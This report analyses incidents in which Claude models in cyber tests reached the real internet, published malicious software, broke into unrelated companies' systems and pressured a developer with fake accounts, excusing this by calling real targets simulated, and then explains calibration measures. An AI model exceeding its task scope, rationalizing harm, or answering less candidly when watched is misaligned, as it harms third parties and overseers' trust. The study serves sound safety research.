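| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
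| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one unrelated company's systems | It recognized a real company and stopped |

Each run involved a single copy of Claude working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 evaluation runs, and the two affected organizations it could reach at the time had noticed nothing. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. That search found nothing else as serious, though it relied on the same family of models to recognize the problem.

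### Mythos 5: stated belief and action come apart

Mythos 5 was right at first to believe it was in a simulation, because the exercise was one. By about the 30th of its 1,881 actions, it had reached the real internet, but it continued to believe it was in a simulation.

At action 81, the model wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing its software on the real internet would be an attack on real people and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic's July account, the model gave two reasons. It didn't recognize the authorities that had certified its connections, which were genuine, and the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was correct but which it took as a sign of staging. On Lewis's view, the model could no longer ignore the possibility that it was on the real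 internet once it had raised it, and these reasons didn't come close to ruling it out. When security scanners later installed its software, the model took them for scripted actors.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of a real system, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be such evidence. During the run, the model had clearly labelled an output that way only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and didn't address the question in 27%.

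These two figures aren't fully comparable, because the copies had to answer a question that the model in the run could skip, and they lacked the context that made a simulation plausible. Someone with good reason to expect a realistic simulation may see something that looks real and still think it is probably part of the simulation. But a simulation's realism makes such evidence uninformative at most, whereas Mythos 5 tended to treat it as a further sign of simulation.

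The model's answers also changed over the run. The investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the software, although evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating. The surrounding software twice replaced the model's history with a summary. Acknowledgements fell to almost nothing after the first replacement and rose to about 40% after the second, so the model's answers depended partly on how its history was summarized.

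When the model admitted a small chance of real harm and the investigators asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the investigator pointed out that it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%, though it had learned nothing new about the target.

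The model also admitted possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that no operator would read (27% against 13%). Its answers were slightly less candid right after dangerous actions than after harmless ones (13% against 17%), but that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

The investigators edited the evidence and resampled the model's responses to test whether any of this affected what it did. At action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan, they added signs that the target system was real. The share of samples in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. At an earlier point, before it had done any harm, it acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of samples, whether the added signs pointed to a real system, a fake one, or neither.

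On one reading, Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had little to do with why it acted. A more cautious reading is that it may have acted on its belief, but would have held back only if it was nearly certain that its victims were real. The graders counted any statement that the target might be real, so a model whose confidence that the target was real rose from 2% to 20% would count as having completely changed its statement, even though it still thought a simulation much more likely.

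The most direct edit fits that second reading. Anthropic added a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation or replica. The model then never continued with its original approach, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So whether the host was real could affect the model's actions, but only when the answer was unambiguous. Mythos 5 had never systematically tested its surroundings to settle the question. Anthropic calls this negligent, because parts of the plan, such as searching for cryptocurrency, were unlikely to be part of any exercise.

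A reminder about scope had less effect when the model had kept working after receiving it. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing in its context was a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this momentum and saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7.

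### Signs of doubt in the activations

Anthropic used its template lens to check whether Mythos 5 privately doubted that it was in a simulation. The lens searched the model's activations for words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", in sentences where the model called its surroundings a simulation. It found them at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text, although the sentences themselves contained no hedging. The natural language autoencoder described the surroundings as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called them simulated. For example, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, and the autoencoder described a real payment page that had just loaded.

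These descriptions don't necessarily reveal a hidden belief. They may use the word "real" because the page looks exactly like thousands of real pages in the training data. The 19% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder describes known simulations as real.

The same tool found signs of rationalization in 103 (about 4%) of 2,430 answers in which the model said its actions were harmless. These signs, like the phrase "building a justification for continuing", may only describe the argument the model was writing. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

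### The internal research model: a test with the wrong result

The internal research model, which Anthropic thinks is about as capable as Mythos 5, did try to find out where it was. Its practice target shut down automatically partway through the task. While searching for it, the model reached the public internet and used about 50,000 tokens to run experiments and reason about whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then attacked some neighbouring systems, believing they were other competitors' practice targets.

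Unlike Mythos 5, it had found some evidence on both sides. A security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but a well-known public storage location was missing, and one reply came back faster than the model thought possible over a real connection. In its written reasoning, the model counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no view on the rest. A separate copy of the model, shown each piece alone, judged that 66% pointed to the real internet. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5, because it covers only a period when the model was considering the question. In 75% of replays of the same period, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original error wasn't a fluke.

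Even a fair count of the signs would not have shown whether the system was real, because some signs are much stronger evidence than others. A fast reply, for example, is weak evidence because it has many ordinary explanations. The model also gave far too little weight to the possibility that someone had made a mistake with the network.

Much later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic presented this as a hopeful sign in July, but the September experiments made it look more like luck. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 400 actions about 90% of the time. But if the model continues for a reason that persists from one stretch to the next, it might never stop.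 Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Evidence did affect this model's behavior. It never backed off when the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, but always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it left the targets there alone but then looked for other targets that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching like this will eventually encounter a real system that it can mistake for a simulated one. But this model always gave up soon after losing its target if the instructions offered a way to end the task, so it wasn't trying to attack in all circumstances.

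When the investigators suggested to the model that it had explained away signs that the internet was real, it admitted some bias in every answer and fully agreed in 60%. In 28%, it also changed its mind about where it was. The question was leading, so these admissions are weaker evidence than the comparison of 31% with 66%.

In another question, the model had to say whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued, usually arguing that the target was simulated. This can be consistent, since a person may do things in a rehearsal that they would never do for real. The autoencoder showed a stable sign of rationalization in ten of the 210 answers, too few to explain the other 200. It showed no such sign in the answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

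### Opus 4.7: real, and supposedly permitted

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing to find the flag on its practice target, it came across a real company with nearly the same name and a web application it could reach. It noted in its reasoning that this was a real website with real users, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because of its name and because the site was reachable.

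When Anthropic questioned the model at points during the attack, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorization. In a third question, Anthropic asked it to divide its confidence between three possibilities. On average, it gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

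When the investigators replayed key moments, the model raised the question of ownership or permission on its own in only 1.5% of the re-runs. When they asked it who had granted the authorization, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had no authorization. This question was also leading, but to answer it the model only had to notice that it couldn't name anyone.

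The investigators then edited what the model saw and counted how often it went on to touch the real company's systems:

| Added to the transcript | Any contact | Contact beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A firm note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

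The registration record confirmed something Opus 4.7 already believed, so the model had no reason to change course. The banner and the note contradicted the belief it was acting on. An investigator who tested only signs of realism could have concluded that Opus 4.7 ignored all evidence.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. After accidentally cutting off its own practice target, it tried to abandon the task, but a software fault prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run. It never described its surroundings as a simulation, but in 87% of its reasoning blocks it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise. In about 1%, it considered that they might belong to someone unrelated. Anthropic has examined this case less closely than the others and finds it the least worrying of the four, largely because the model tried to stop.

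### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that runs the model). It said the false prompt had led the models, "arguably reasonably", to their mistake. Anthropic's newest model had stopped when it realized its mistake. Even then, the company said that the lengths Mythos 5 had gone to fell short of good behaviour, whatever the model believed.

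By September, Anthropic was describing two alignment failures. Biased reasoning meant reading evidence selectively in ways that justified what the model was doing. Recklessness meant continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. The company still regards the open connection as the immediate cause, and it found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did.

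thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin that the company had also told Congress that the hacking was best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Taken literally, that phrase is compatible with the September findings, since a model can pursue exactly the goal it was given and still reason badly about whom it may harm on the way. But it would have left a reader thinking that the models had behaved properly on the information they had.

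The false prompt explains why the models first believed they were in a simulation, and an evidentialist would allow that belief at first. It doesn't explain why copies of the same models interpreted the same outputs so differently, or account for Opus 4.7, which thought the company was real.

Training may have contributed. Many of the environments in which Claude learns are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it justified paying for a ticket with a colleague's card by saying, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. But these excuses became less common as training went on, which suggests that training was not steadily rewarding them, and Anthropic found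 no single cause.

### Replications in which the model was right

Seven runs are a small sample, so Anthropic built a simulated version. A language model acting as an automated auditor gave each model a capture-the-flag task on a realistic imitation of the internet. The only solution to the task lay outside the stated scope. A grader counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

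Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improve on the earlier Mythos 5, but not on the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 21% and 22%. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

Every model that did severe harm had first said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm when they did conclude this.

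In the replication, the agent was right to conclude that it was in a simulation. Language models played the auditor's "people", and an agent that noticed this in their writing had good evidence that no human was at the other end. In the real incidents, calling the internet a simulation was a mistake that investigators could trace to biased reading. The same words in the replication might come from the same bias or from an accurate reading of the clues, and the rate of harmful actions isn't enough to tell which. Anthropic acknowledges this and did not repeat its detailed analysis of the evidence on these runs.

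Replaying the real transcripts avoids part of the problem, because their material came from the real internet. When models took over at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself about 23% of the time. On the internal research model's transcript, though, Opus 5 almost never declined. Each replay lasted one turn and began with another model's reasoning, so the replays show little about what the newer models would have done from the start.

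Another set of simulated tasks, covering ordinary software and data work, measured how often models tried to get past their sandbox's boundary. Mythos 5 did so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models on these tasks too, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6.

### What outside investigators have found

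METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the four incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, but its findings do not appear to be public yet. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that internal risk report. METR's November 5 report concerned Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that it is separate from the hacking investigation.

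The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied a fifth incident, which occurred in its own tests of Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, and that the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst of these runs, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm. This kind of behaviour can therefore occur without a false statement about internet access.

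iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning that the software-hosting site GitHub was "genuinely real". It apparently decided all the same that the developers it found there belonged to the exercise. This is the belief that Mythos 5 expressed in a quarter of its harmful runs in Anthropic's replication, but here the people were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created AISI's test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less marked results. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*,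 the researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks didn't fall. The model's faulty arguments were always that a target was simulated, never that it was real.

That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route. The statement's position might explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output, while AISI's sentence was part of a summary of earlier work. In Anthropic's scope experiment, a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

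Another confound in AISI's replication is that the targets really were simulated, so the edited summary was false and the model may have been right to disbelieve it. The mismatch between its answers and its actions is harder to excuse. If it thought the people were fake, it should have said so when asked about harm, and if it thought they were real, it should not have attacked.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models do better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

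## How calibration is defined and measured

In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. The target was real, but that doesn't prove the estimate was bad, because things with a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. Since a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right, researchers compare many of a model's estimates with what turned out to be true.

To explain the standard test, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, borrow an illustration from the statistician Philip Dawid. On the days when a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage the forecaster announces. In symbols, let c be the confidence an agent gives to a claim, and let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The agent is calibrated if, for every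 confidence p that it uses:

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

An agent can be badly calibrated even when its average confidence matches the fraction of claims that are true. Suppose it gives 90% confidence to claims that are always false and 10% to an equal number of claims that are always true. Its average confidence is 50% and half the claims are true, but its confidence is misleading because it is higher for the false claims.

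### Ten repairs

Suppose an agent makes ten server repairs and says each time that it is 90% sure the repair worked, but only six did.

A reliability diagram sorts claims into groups (bins) by stated confidence and plots the share of true claims in each group against the group's average confidence. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident agent's points lie below it. For example, an agent that states every claim with 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a single point, below the diagonal.

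The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number, the average gap between confidence and success rate across the groups, weighted by each group's share of the claims. Here there is only one group, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

The Brier score doesn't need groups. It is the average of (c − Y)² over all claims, so lower is better:

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33

If the agent had said 60% every time, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score would be (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the engineer choose which repairs to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant forecast can be calibrated without showing which answers are right.

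A more useful agent might give 80% confidence to five of the repairs, of which four worked, and 40% to the other five, of which two worked. It is also perfectly calibrated, and the engineer can use its figures to decide where to look first. The usual measure of this ability to discriminate between successes and failures is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the two are tied in ten, and the failure has the higher confidence in two, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24 = 0.71. Random confidence would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

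In 1973, Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared distance between each group's confidence and its success rate. Despite the name, a higher value is worse. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, so it is higher when an agent separates likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty depends only on the tasks. With a 60% success rate, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, regardless of the agent's stated confidence.

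| Stated confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% for the same first five, 95% for the rest | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The last agent ranks the repairs exactly as well as the one above it, so an engineer who has time to check only five repairs would do equally well with either. But if the shop automatically accepts every repair that an agent is at least 90% sure of, it will accept all ten of the last agent's repairs, including the four that failed.

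### Why the Brier score rewards honest confidence

Suppose an agent believes that a repair has a 60% chance of having worked, and wonders what number to report. If it believes p and reports q, it expects a Brier score of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on what the agent reports, and the first is zero only if the agent reports what it believes. Reporting 90% would raise the expected score from 0.24 to 0.33. A scoring rule is called proper if an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

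Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome, an agent that believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%. ECE isn't proper either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can push ECE toward zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. A proper rule gives the agent no reason to misreport what it believes, but it can't give the agent knowledge it lacks.

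### How bins and small samples mislead

Suppose an agent assigns 82% confidence to five claims, all true, and 98% to five others, four of which are true. If the researcher puts all ten in one bin, the average confidence is 90%, the success rate is 90% and the ECE is zero. If she gives each group its own bin, the ECE is 0.18, because the agent is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which of several methods appears best.

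Narrow bins cause a different error because each contains few claims. A perfectly calibrated agent that says 90% about ten repairs will often succeed on eight or ten of them rather than nine, and ECE counts a chance deviation in either direction as miscalibration. Its ECE would average about 0.07 with ten repairs and about 0.008 with a thousand. For the agent that succeeded on six out of ten, overconfidence is still the best explanation, since an agent with a true success rate of 90% would succeed on six or fewer only about 1.3% of the time. But ten repairs are too few to estimate precisely how overconfident it is. A 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 31% to 83%.

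### How to get a confidence from a language model

All these measures need a confidence for each claim. There are several ways to get one from a language model, and the results don't always agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its statements are poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

Using token probabilities doesn't require asking the model anything, because it computes one for every token it writes. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product falls as the answer gets longer. With 20 tokens at 95% each, it is 36%, so researchers often use an average per token instead. A more serious problem is that token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, rather than how likely the claim is to be true. A model that is certain that orders_2 is a copy may divide its probability between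 "test copy" and "copy for testing". If the model reasons first, the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens all get probabilities near 100%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) measured an ECE of 0.36 for token probabilities on a model that answered 63% of its questions correctly. They still separated its correct answers from its wrong ones better than any other method in that test, with an AUROC of 0.72. Many companies don't give customers access to token probabilities.

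Any model can be asked to state its confidence as a number, but this method fails if the number doesn't express whatever uncertainty the model has. The wording of the question also matters. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt for multiple-choice questions explained that 25 meant a random guess among four options. Some questions were impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models often gave 25% as their confidence on these questions, although they guessed right more often than that. They may have been repeating the prompt's definition of a guess instead of estimating anything. Stated confidences can also be incoherent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several incompatible answers to the same question, the model's confidences in them often added up to more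 than 100%.

A researcher can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. If eight out of ten samples answer "copy", its confidence in that answer is 80%. This method fails when the same misleading clue affects every sample. A model that infers from the name that orders_2 is a copy may do so all ten times, and the ten matching answers are then no better evidence than one. Sampling ten times also takes ten times as much compute as asking once.

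Semantic entropy refines the counting by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread, and it is zero if every sample falls into one group. Suppose ten samples contain three different phrasings of "it's a copy", which occur four, three and two times, and one answer that the database is live. Counted as four different answers, they have an entropy of 1.28. Counted as two meanings, nine to one, they have an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how consistent the answers are. Grouping by meaning breaks down for agents because, as Lin and colleagues point out, whether two actions are equivalent also depends on their consequences. "Delete orders_2" and "delete orders_2 after a backup" could easily end up in one group despite their different consequences. Semantic entropy is also zero when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

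The last method is to train a probe on the model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. This requires many answers already marked right or wrong, and the probe may learn features that predict correctness only on those questions. Damani and colleagues trained a probe that had an ECE of 0.10 on the kind of questions it had learned from and 0.38 on six other datasets. A separate model trained for the same task did better, but its ECE also rose, from 0.07 to 0.24.

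Researchers can adjust a model's confidence after measuring its calibration. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one constant, chosen on examples with known answers, and usually makes extreme probabilities more moderate. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) applied it to the token probabilities of agents answering GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.14, so confidence matched accuracy more closely on average. AUROC stayed at 0.61, which means the adjusted confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

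### Why training can make a model overconfident

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and is graded with the logarithmic score, which is proper. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that this tends to produce calibration. If the model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low above some threshold, rescaling them would improve its score, so training should already have made that change. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less well after reinforcement learning.

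Calibration of this kind doesn't stop a model from inventing things. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a model with good, calibrated predictions of text must produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model has no pattern to learn from, so it spreads its probability over many dates. Each probability may be sensible, but when the model states a birthday, it has to pick one date, and the reader sees a plain assertion. After pretraining, developers can train the model to avoid this error by saying "I don't know".

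Kalai and colleagues argue that later training and testing mostly discourage models from answering "I don't know". Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If a model assigns its best guess a 10% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.1 points for guessing and zero for abstaining, so it should always guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gives partial credit.

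"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some target t. A correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, and declining to answer scores zero. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so the expected score from answering is −1 for a model that is 80% sure and +0.5 for one that is 95% sure.

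This explains why models guess, but not fully why they claim to be sure. An ordinary test doesn't score stated confidence, so a model that guesses and adds "I'm only 10% sure" gets the same score as one that guesses and says nothing. Training on human preferences helps to explain the rest. Developers often train a model on the judgements of a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that chat-trained models are markedly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from a user.

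### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers who reward only correct answers could include confidence in the reward instead. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence q. Its reward was the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not) minus the squared difference between q and the outcome.

With the Brier penalty and the extra point for correctness combined, a model does best by choosing its most probable answer and reporting its true confidence. With the Brier penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With the extra point, an honestly reported answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². At 70% that is 0.49, while the deliberately wrong answer scores 0. The logarithmic score wouldn't guarantee this result, because its penalties have no upper limit. At 50%, an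 honest answer would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 multi-article questions from HotpotQA. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so that it would sometimes have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

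| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness has exactly the scores it would get by claiming to be 100% sure of every answer. It gets 63% of its answers right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 37 points, and its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding confidence to the reward nearly eliminated the gap on HotpotQA, with almost no loss of accuracy. The first row is compatible with the claim that pretrained models are well calibrated, because that claim is about token probabilities and these figures are about the confidence the model stated. Learning to predict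 text well doesn't teach a model to report its own success rate.

Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before giving a numerical confidence. When the researchers told the trained model to skip this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

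Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. An agent that is right 69% of the time when it says it is 90% confident should not delete databases on its own judgement. The experiment also hasn't shown that the method works equally well for a large model trained on many kinds of tasks.

### Results for current models

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of what we know about 2026 models therefore comes from outside researchers, whose results vary greatly with the questions they ask.

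ConfidenceBench consists of 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of famous books, and facts that nobody could look up. Fifteen models each answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, with ECEs of 0.07 and 0.09. The only human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105 with an ECE of 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, was by far the worst, with a Brier score of 0.367.

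The two winners reached the same score in different ways. A model that states its overall accuracy every time gets a Brier score equal to Murphy's uncertainty term, which would be 0.18 for Opus 4.6 (76% accurate) and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (83% accurate). Opus 4.6 improved on its baseline by about twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, so its confidence figures were more informative, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got more answers right. The same comparison weakens one of the paper's findings. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five models did worse than the 0.1875 that random guessing with honest 25% confidence would earn. But a good Brier score is easy to get for a forecaster who is nearly always wrong and knows it. Only Flash-Lite did clearly worse than it would have by stating its own accuracy every time.

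*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence on a scale that went up to five. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.12 to 0.13. Errors at the top level matter more than the average if an agent will be allowed to act only when it is very sure. These errors were below 0.01 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Opus 4.5, but the paper considers most of the other models' top ratings unsafe to rely on.

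Calibration is much worse on harder questions. Scale AI, a data company, publishes results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, and calculates each model's calibration error from its stated confidence. An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces the figures from February 2026: 46% for Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that did best on ConfidenceBench. The comparison with ConfidenceBench isn't exact. Scale AI squares the gaps before averaging them, then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. FutureHouse, a research organisation, has also suggested that about 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, which would make a model that knew the right answer look overconfident. Neither problem seems big enough to explain the difference between 7% and 46%. A more likely reason is that Opus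 4.6 answered only 34% of the exam's questions correctly and didn't lower its confidence nearly enough to match.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) used questions whose answers nobody knew. In August 2026, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent up to three weeks on them. The researchers removed problems that had already been solved or had faulty statements, which left 87.

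| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 conjectures, but it solved nine. Its ECE was 0.51, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received by saying 10% every time. But its AUROC was 0.71, the same as for the last agent in the repair example. It solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, more than three times the rate for the rest. A mathematician could use the model's probabilities to decide which conjectures to try first, but not to predict whether the model would solve them. The bottom row contains only one conjecture, so it provides no evidence about the model's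 high-confidence forecasts.

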